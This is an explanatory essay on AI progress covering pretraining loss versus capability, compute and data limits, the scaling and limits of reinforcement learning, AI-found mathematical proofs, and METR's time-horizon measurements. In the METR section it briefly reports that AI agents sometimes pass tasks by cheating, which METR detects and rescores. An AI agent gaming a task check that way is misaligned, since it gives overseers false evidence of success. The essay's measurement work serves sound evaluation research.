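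| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal at prediction but 22 points apart in ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this difference to RL. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower in ability. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

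A developer can also game the measure. As oaoage explains, changing the training mix or the test format can change the result. Each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes of the companies' curves can be compared.

Loss therefore did not capture much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, and it may overstate the progress of 2026. Techkoll describes a METR research note of 5 December that found no matching break in two broad capability indexes, Epoch AI's and METR's own. Measured ability has not sped up sevenfold along with the fall in loss. METR's hypothesis is that models also differ in how effectively they use extra reasoning tokens. Benchmarks let models reason at length, so improvement in this skill can raise scores while loss stays the same. This improvement may have slowed when loss began falling quickly.

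None of this shows that RL could work without pretraining. The models in the table all started from a network at least as good at prediction as GPT-4, so their scores don't show how much the same RL would have improved a weaker one. OpenAI's chart also doesn't show how much compute each improvement took. Raschka would like to see it with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would show whether OpenAI is getting more from the same computing power or only using more of it.

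### Money, power and chips

Of the three trends behind effective compute, spending is the most likely to slow first. If it kept growing 2.5 times a year, a company that spent $20 billion on hardware this year, about as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, would have to spend $780 billion a year by 2030 and almost $2 trillion by 2031. Investors might pay for that if AI were already doing a large share of the economy's work. Without the income from that work, the growth rate has to fall, probably within a few years.

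Electricity sets a similar limit. Companies are now building data-centre campuses that draw about a gigawatt. If one company's demand grew from there in step with its spending, it would need 39 gigawatts after four years, roughly 8% of average US electricity use, and about half of average US use after six. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so more spending cannot quickly remove this limit. Spending also adds computing power only if factories can make enough chips. When orders exceed production, prices rise and computing power per dollar improves less.

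Training runs have more room to grow in the next year or two. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that Reflection AI pretrained its recent model Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks, then ran RL on 10,500 of them for four weeks. Each chip uses roughly 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so the RL stage drew about 21 megawatts, or 2% of a gigawatt campus. The biggest American companies train on a larger scale and also need their campuses for experiments and for serving customers, but they could still make their largest runs several times bigger by giving them a greater share of the chips they already have.

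Pretraining gets only part of that share. Beam's RL took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as its pretraining, and Lambert considers it typical for RL to take more. A company's total effective compute can grow tenfold while the part that lowers pretraining loss grows much less, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

Genewein and colleagues think the trends might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would mean about a thousand times today's effective compute. They also think today's paradigm might reach its natural limits by then. Limits on money and electricity make a slowdown around 2030 more likely than a halt before 2028. These limits therefore matter less for faster forecasts, such as Kokotajlo's and Patel's, than for slower ones. If AI has not automated much of its own research by about 2030, the growth in computing power that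 has driven progress so far will probably be slowing.

### Is there enough text?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion. As a rule of thumb, training data should grow with the square root of computing power, so fourfold annual growth in computing power doubles the text needed each year. At that rate, a developer starting from 33 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in just over three years.

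The leading companies may be closer to the limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggest that the largest models can be trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. They explain that developers use so much text because a smaller network is cheaper to run, and more training text can make up for its size. Developers may use up to 100 times the amount that would make the best use of the training budget.

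The quality of training text has mattered as much as the quantity. Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small networks with different combinations of the two. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient, while those in networks and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Recent collections draw on the whole web, and some use a trained classifier to pick out the text that improves a model.

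The two gains were mostly independent. Multiplied together, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below the usual estimate of 3. The experiment used many orders of magnitude less computing power than a serious training run, which could explain the gap. Patel and Han argue that better network designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. They also expect careful selection to matter less for large networks, which have room for mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a developer has to repeat it dozens of times, which gives worse results.

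If companies have nearly used up the web, and selection can improve a fixed stock of text only to a limited extent, the largest source of past efficiency gains will fade. Developers would then depend on text that models write themselves. Patel and Han did not test whether such text can enlarge a collection without harming the model, but say they have no particular reason to think it can't. Genewein and colleagues are fairly optimistic that self-generated data will fill the gap, especially records of AI agents acting in simulations and in the real world. The best sign so far that they are right is that OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, when a shortage of text should already have begun to slow progress. But that loss was measured on code, where a program can run what a model writes and discard whatever fails. Companies have no comparably easy way to filter a model's essays on history or its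 medical advice.

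## Does more reinforcement learning add new abilities, and where does it level off?

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 is far more capable, and RL probably explains much of the difference. If more RL kept producing gains like that, AI could keep improving even in years when pretraining did not improve. But the gains from RL flatten as training goes on, at least for any one model. Some researchers also think RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. If they are right, pretraining would still limit what a model can do.

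### How the gains flatten

Until late 2025, researchers outside the leading companies had no good way to predict what a longer RL run would achieve. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* that it was a poorly kept secret that these companies predicted the learning curve, a method that is simple to describe but hard to copy.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published a method for doing this. The team, which did much of the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems they had held back, and recorded the average share of correct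 attempts, or pass rate. After an early jump, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. Cmid is the amount of training that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

This example uses A = 0.61, the ceiling the team found for its best recipe, ScaleRL. The other values, R0 = 0.30, B = 1 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours, are only illustrative.

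| Training (GPU-hours) | (Cmid ÷ C)^B | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 64,000 | 0.0625 | 0.59 |

The first quadrupling of compute adds about nine percentage points, the second adds about four, and a third, to 256,000 GPU-hours, would add just over one. The team's largest run had a steeper curve, with B = 1.70. At that value, once training is well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the ceiling.

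To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of this run and predicted the next 50,000. The results stayed close to the prediction, with a ceiling of 0.645. When fitted to the same data, a power law, which researchers use for pretraining, predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. The test was fairly modest because the prediction covered only a doubling of compute. The formula is still useful to developers because some recipes that learn quickly at first have low ceilings, and it can reveal this before developers have spent most of the money.

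### What raises the ceiling

The curve describes one model learning from one set of problems. In these experiments, more compute meant going through the same problems more times, so a plateau shows that this model has learned nearly everything it can from these problems with this training recipe. Performance can level off at a higher point with a different model, new problems or a better recipe.

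One of the largest improvements came from reducing rounding error. During RL, some chips generate the attempts while others update the weights. The two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, which makes it sensitive to small discrepancies. When the team calculated the network's last layer with more precise, 32-bit numbers, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Identical runs differ by only about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the team had added its other improvements, so the gains from separate changes can't simply be added together.

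Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed learning at first. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect. The researchers also trained a much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, which had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretrained models can therefore make RL more productive, which is one reason a slowdown in pretraining would matter even to a company that uses most of its compute for RL.

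Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how best to divide an RL compute budget between more problems per batch, more attempts at each problem and more training steps. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three small models. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose, then leveled off. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts worked best at high budgets, and 2,048 gave no further improvement. They argue that such a limit should be expected when the model and the problems are fixed. Similarly, making a network larger eventually stops helping if the amount of training text stays the same.

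AI companies keep changing both the pretrained network and the collection of problems, and each change starts a new curve. How far RL can go in practice therefore depends on the supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future research to find a law that relates the ceiling to model size, pretraining and the supply of problems. Without such a law, a developer who can predict where the current run will level off can't say much about where the next generation of models will.

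### Scaling laws in games

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test of prediction. The team trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. These networks are not language models, and they learned from scratch, without pretraining on text.

The researchers needed a smoother measure than the game score, since an agent can improve for a long time before it earns more points. They had every agent play the same 1,024 versions of a game, counted the higher scorer on each version as the winner, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, the ratings rose by nearly the same amount. In Craftax, an agent trained with ten times the compute gained about 224 points, enough to beat the agent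 trained with less about 78% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues then used these laws to plan a run with 100 times as much compute as the largest runs used to forecast performance. The agent raised the best published result on Craftax from 20.6% to 54.0%, although it played far more of the game than the earlier record holder. Its rating was about 81 points lower than predicted, and the Starpilot agent fell short by almost the same amount. This could be the start of a plateau, but two runs are too few to tell.

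Over one range of compute in Craftax, a smaller network beat a larger one. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which earns points. They then learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more, and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to. Since the new skill replaced the old one, the larger network's extra capacity helped little, while the smaller network could practise more for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment. Their result also suggests a difficulty in training one system on thousands of different tasks, because progress on one can worsen performance on another. Cheng and colleagues found interference between problems in language models too, and reduced it by having the models make more attempts at each problem.

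### Was the ability already there?

A model's pass rate can rise because the model has learned to solve new problems, or because it now usually solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. The ScaleRL curve tracks the average pass rate, so it can't show which of these is happening.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL adds new abilities by giving each model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with only a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If RL teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both have 256 attempts.

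It usually wasn't. This table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| RL training steps | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL almost tripled the model's success on a single attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams, and six RL algorithms gave similar results. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

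Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved from a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Their explanation is that RL can reward only what the model produces. Go has few enough legal moves that a program can start with random play and find good moves by itself. A language model chooses from about 100,000 tokens at every step, and nearly all random sequences are nonsense. Pretraining solves this problem by making sensible attempts likely, but it also keeps the model close to the kinds of reasoning it has already learned. Yue and colleagues also examined distillation, in which a model gets new reasoning from outside by training on the written reasoning of a stronger model. They found that the distilled model could solve problems that the original could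 not.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a more recent study of a smaller model, reached a similar conclusion. It examined 29 school mathematics problems on which the model's most probable answer was correct only after RL. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts. The paper concludes that a short period of RL mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training can modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

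### What longer training and harder problems add

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps on 2,000 problems, so the model saw each problem nearly 30 times. They left open whether much more RL would give a different result. DeepSeek ran RL for 10,400 steps on a far larger model to produce R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without worked examples.

Some evidence suggests that longer runs do add new abilities. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using several techniques to keep the training stable and the answers varied. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond those available to the original model. The ScaleRL runs were about three and a half times as long, but their measure was the average pass rate, so they add little to this dispute.

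The effect of RL also depends on how hard the training problems are. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on problems it already solved about half the time, extra attempts mainly made it more consistent. On problems it solved at most once in 16 attempts, extra attempts mainly increased the number it could solve at all, because they gave it more chances to find a rare success that RL could reinforce. An experiment that uses mostly easy problems will therefore tend to find that RL only brings out existing ability.

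The model still learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by identifying problems that a model failed 256 times in a row or solved only after dozens of attempts. They gave the model worked solutions to 20 of these, continued with RL, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point.

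This result partly supports Yue and colleagues, since the missing ideas came from a teacher. A company with the world's strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher. It could pay human experts to write solutions, or give its model much more time on a hard problem, then train it on the successful attempts, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Only the second method is available for problems that nobody can solve.

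The distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it a new ability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right and has an independent 90% chance of success on each. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so in a test with 256 attempts it would almost certainly fail every time and appear unable to do the task. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do something that was practically impossible before. Whether the model already had the ability before RL therefore depends on how many attempts are counted, and Yue and colleagues note that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution.

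This may be why RL seems more powerful on agents' work than on short mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a response to the philosopher Toby Ord, states that RL has enabled models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of thinking time, including many of those METR uses to measure time horizons. Like Ord, it attributes this largely to RL teaching models to use longer outputs productively.

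### How much can a model learn from pass or fail?

Ord doubts RL for a different reason. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information a model receives from pretraining and from RL.

In pretraining, the network learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. Once the network can predict most of the text, each new token provides less information, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the training. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, a whole attempt provides at most one bit. It provides the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. If the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, each result provides about a third of a bit on average.

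An attempt at a hard reasoning problem might take 10,000 tokens, so the model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For an agent's task that takes a million tokens, it receives at most 0.000001 bits per token, around a millionth of what pretraining provides. The ratio gets worse as tasks get longer, which is a difficulty for this route because it requires AI to learn to carry out projects that last weeks or months.

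Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than the maximum from pretraining text. Developers can also give partial credit in RL, and knowing that a solution worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from the results of its games, so a system can become extremely good at one thing from a sparse signal. Ord guesses that RL produces great depth in the areas a company trains on, but that the breadth of pretraining is harder to reproduce. DeepMind's early RL systems for Atari games fit this, since training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

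In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates how much RL it takes to improve performance. On OpenAI's published chart for its o1 model, 100 times as much thinking time raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that, at that rate, it takes 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. He argues that companies could afford such increases only because they had started with so little RL.

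RL runs no longer start with so little compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute for the RL of R1-Zero as for its pretraining. Reflection AI's Beam used at least 170% as much chip time for RL as for pretraining, so with another hundredfold increase in RL, a model like it would take more than 60 times as much chip time to train.

Epoch AI thinks Ord puts too much weight on a few points from a chart whose compute axis has no numbers. It points out that in the ScaleRL study, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as an older one on similar tests, so better algorithms can partly substitute for more compute. Newer models can also reach the same score with fewer tokens. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and in December a newer one needed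 about 5 million.

Ord's calculation is a good reason not to expect another large improvement from repeating the RL of 2024 with more chips. It is much weaker as a forecast of what RL will achieve, because training methods, pretrained models and problem sets have also been improving. In 2026, AI produced mathematics that no human had produced.

### Proofs that were not in the training data

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts came to believe that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage over the grid grows as a power of the number of points. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI describes the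 model as a general-purpose reasoning model.

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to deserving publication in a top journal. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved substantially on its result within weeks.

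More is known about how a Claude model found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic recounts that an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When the employee told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens in total. If a developer trained a model on attempts of that length and scored them only as pass or fail, each attempt would provide at most one bit of information, which is the kind of inefficiency Ord has in mind.

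The origins of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations are more disputed. Scientific American reports that the model's approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on a closely related problem, and alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said its model had solved the related problem independently by totally different means.

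These are a small part of the year's results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can be packed, the disproof of a conjecture about infinite groups, and a proof that certain kinds of circuit need more operations to compute a quantity called the permanent than anyone had shown before. The variety makes it unlikely that the models have mastered only one narrow technique.

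Nobody had written these proofs down, so a model trained on human text can go beyond what that text contains. How much RL contributed is less clear. A proper test would give the same pretrained network, without RL, the same tools and 31 million tokens. The network would probably do badly, because learning to continue text gives it little practice at abandoning 650 failed ideas and organising a team for a day and a half. RL on long tasks trains that kind of persistence.

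The proofs also show that AI could go beyond human achievements even if Yue and colleagues are largely right about RL. Pretraining gives a model some knowledge of almost every branch of mathematics, which no human mathematician has. If RL only makes the model better at choosing and combining techniques it has read about, the combinations can still be new. The unit-distance proof looks like such a combination, as does much of the best human mathematics.

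Some of the problems may also have been easier than they seemed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested to Scientific American that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so simple solutions go unnoticed. OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, and Sutherland said most of it was meant to get the model to make a real effort. A system that keeps trying regardless of a problem's reputation has an advantage on neglected problems, even if it is no more inventive than a good mathematician. We also can't tell from the published successes how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve, so these successes are better evidence of what AI can do at its best than of how often it succeeds.

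New proofs can become training material, which affects where RL levels off. When a model finds a proof after days of searching, its developer can check the proof with a program and then train the next model to find such proofs more quickly. The next model starts with a higher chance of solving problems that were previously out of reach, so RL has successful attempts to reinforce. Mathematics has an endless supply of harder problems, and a proof checker can verify solutions even when no human knows them. Fuzzy tasks lack such a checker, so the same loop may not work for them.

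## Are these systems becoming able to work alone for long periods?

Claude's day and a half of work on the Riemann hypothesis was long for an AI system, but research projects usually last months. To take them over, AI has to make progress on an assignment for days and then weeks, notice its own mistakes and need little correction from people. METR's measurement of time horizons is the best-known evidence that AI is getting better at this.

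### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to AI agents and to skilled people, and measures each task's length by how long the people take. METR researcher David Rein describes some of the tasks in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the easiest, which takes a few seconds, is to pick the file most likely to contain a password from several file names. A medium task is to write 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest is to repair a neural network after part of it has been scrambled. Machine-learning engineers need about eight hours to do that reasonably well.

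METR pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. For times of one, one and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is more than three. These people are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

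An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR looks for attempts that passed by cheating, rescores them, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

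A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though it is often mistaken for how long the agent can keep running. Agents typically finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Giving an agent many small jobs does not lengthen its horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

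### How fast horizons have grown

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds for GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

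Growth in time horizons already seemed to be accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons were doubling faster in 2024 and faster still in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* discusses the trends from the new set, which were about twice as fast as the original trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the technology publication The Information that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months as of November 2026.

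| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 and 2025, larger task set | 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only, larger task set | 3 months | 16 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The forum post predicted that growth would return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November estimate shows no slowdown so far. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, horizons have doubled about four times since GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

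### Why the newest figures are uncertain

AI has improved faster than METR has been able to build harder tests. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly horizons became hard to measure. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was uncertain because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks, so its score depended on a few long ones, and METR had only guessed how long many of those would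 take a person. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, but doubted that her colleagues would be able to measure it.

The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Having people do tasks this long is expensive, so METR had to estimate how long people would take.

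Errors in the human times affect the size of the horizons more than the speed of their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that few people attempted. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

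A doubling also does not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easy range around 2024, which may explain part of that year's acceleration. It can't explain the rapid growth since then, because horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

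### A constant chance of failure

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that people want to leave to a machine. Toby Ord suggested a simple way to estimate the horizon at other success rates. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, measured in human time, and that one unrecovered error ruins the result. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

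success rate = 2^(−t ÷ h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. An agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon (log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32). For 99% success the fraction is only 0.0145, so even an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do only ten-minute tasks that reliably.

If longer tasks simply contain more steps, an agent that halves its chance of failing at each step roughly doubles its horizon. Steady exponential growth in horizons would then mean that the failure rate per step is falling by a constant percentage each month.

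The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The table's figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of LessWrong posts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 4 min | 1 min 17 s | 37 s | 0.15 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
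| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 3 h 52 min | a little over 1 h | about 0.1 |

The gap is particularly wide for Opus 4.6. With a 12-hour half-life, it should succeed at about 94% of one-hour tasks, but its measured success rate is only slightly above 80%. Over 20 such tasks, that means nearly four failures on average instead of the predicted one.

Some of this gap is probably noise. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR staff suspected noise had inflated the 50% estimates for Opus 4.6 and other recent models. Opus 4.6's apparent leap shows up only in the 50% estimate, which is less certain than the 80% one. On the 80% measure, Opus 4.6 is close to the trend from o3 to GPT-5.2.

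The rest of the gap probably exists because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for an AI. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose 16% of tasks, however short, contain something an agent can't do, and the agent has a constant failure rate on the others. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 8 minutes, close to the measured value for Opus 4.6.

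Repeated attempts help less when an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks than when they are random. If an agent fails half the time because of random slips, and a test can detect a good result, three attempts raise its chance of success from 50% to 88%. But if its failures follow GPT-5's pattern, three attempts raise it only to about 63%, since a third of the tasks remain out of reach until training supplies the missing skill.

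The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also affects forecasts. Under Ord's model, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours to complete a week's work (40 hours) with 80% reliability. If the true ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.1, it would need 400 hours. If the 50% horizon starts at 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach the lower figure in about six months and the higher one in a year, so the gap would not delay reliable long work by much.

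### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Most involve software, machine learning or computer security. Ordinary jobs involve unclear requests, other people and knowledge that nobody has written down. METR acknowledges this difference. It found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests.

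Rein gives practical reasons for the choice. METR is especially concerned about risks from AI that is good at programming, security and AI research, and results in these fields are easier to check. AI companies also concentrate on these fields, which Rein agrees could make AI look more capable than it is in other fields. But he argues that if their training methods are general, companies may be able to apply them to other work fairly easily.

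In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an agent with a one-week horizon in software might have a horizon of only minutes in another kind of work.

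The best evidence about real work comes from AI companies that have measured their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how well coding agents do tasks its researchers assign. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. These results suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, far below the working week reported for METR's tasks.

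Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is even larger at higher reliability. METR had not measured all the models the companies used, so Naam estimated their METR horizons from a general index of AI ability. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times the horizon on Google's. For the strongest models on 1 September, he estimates a METR horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend.

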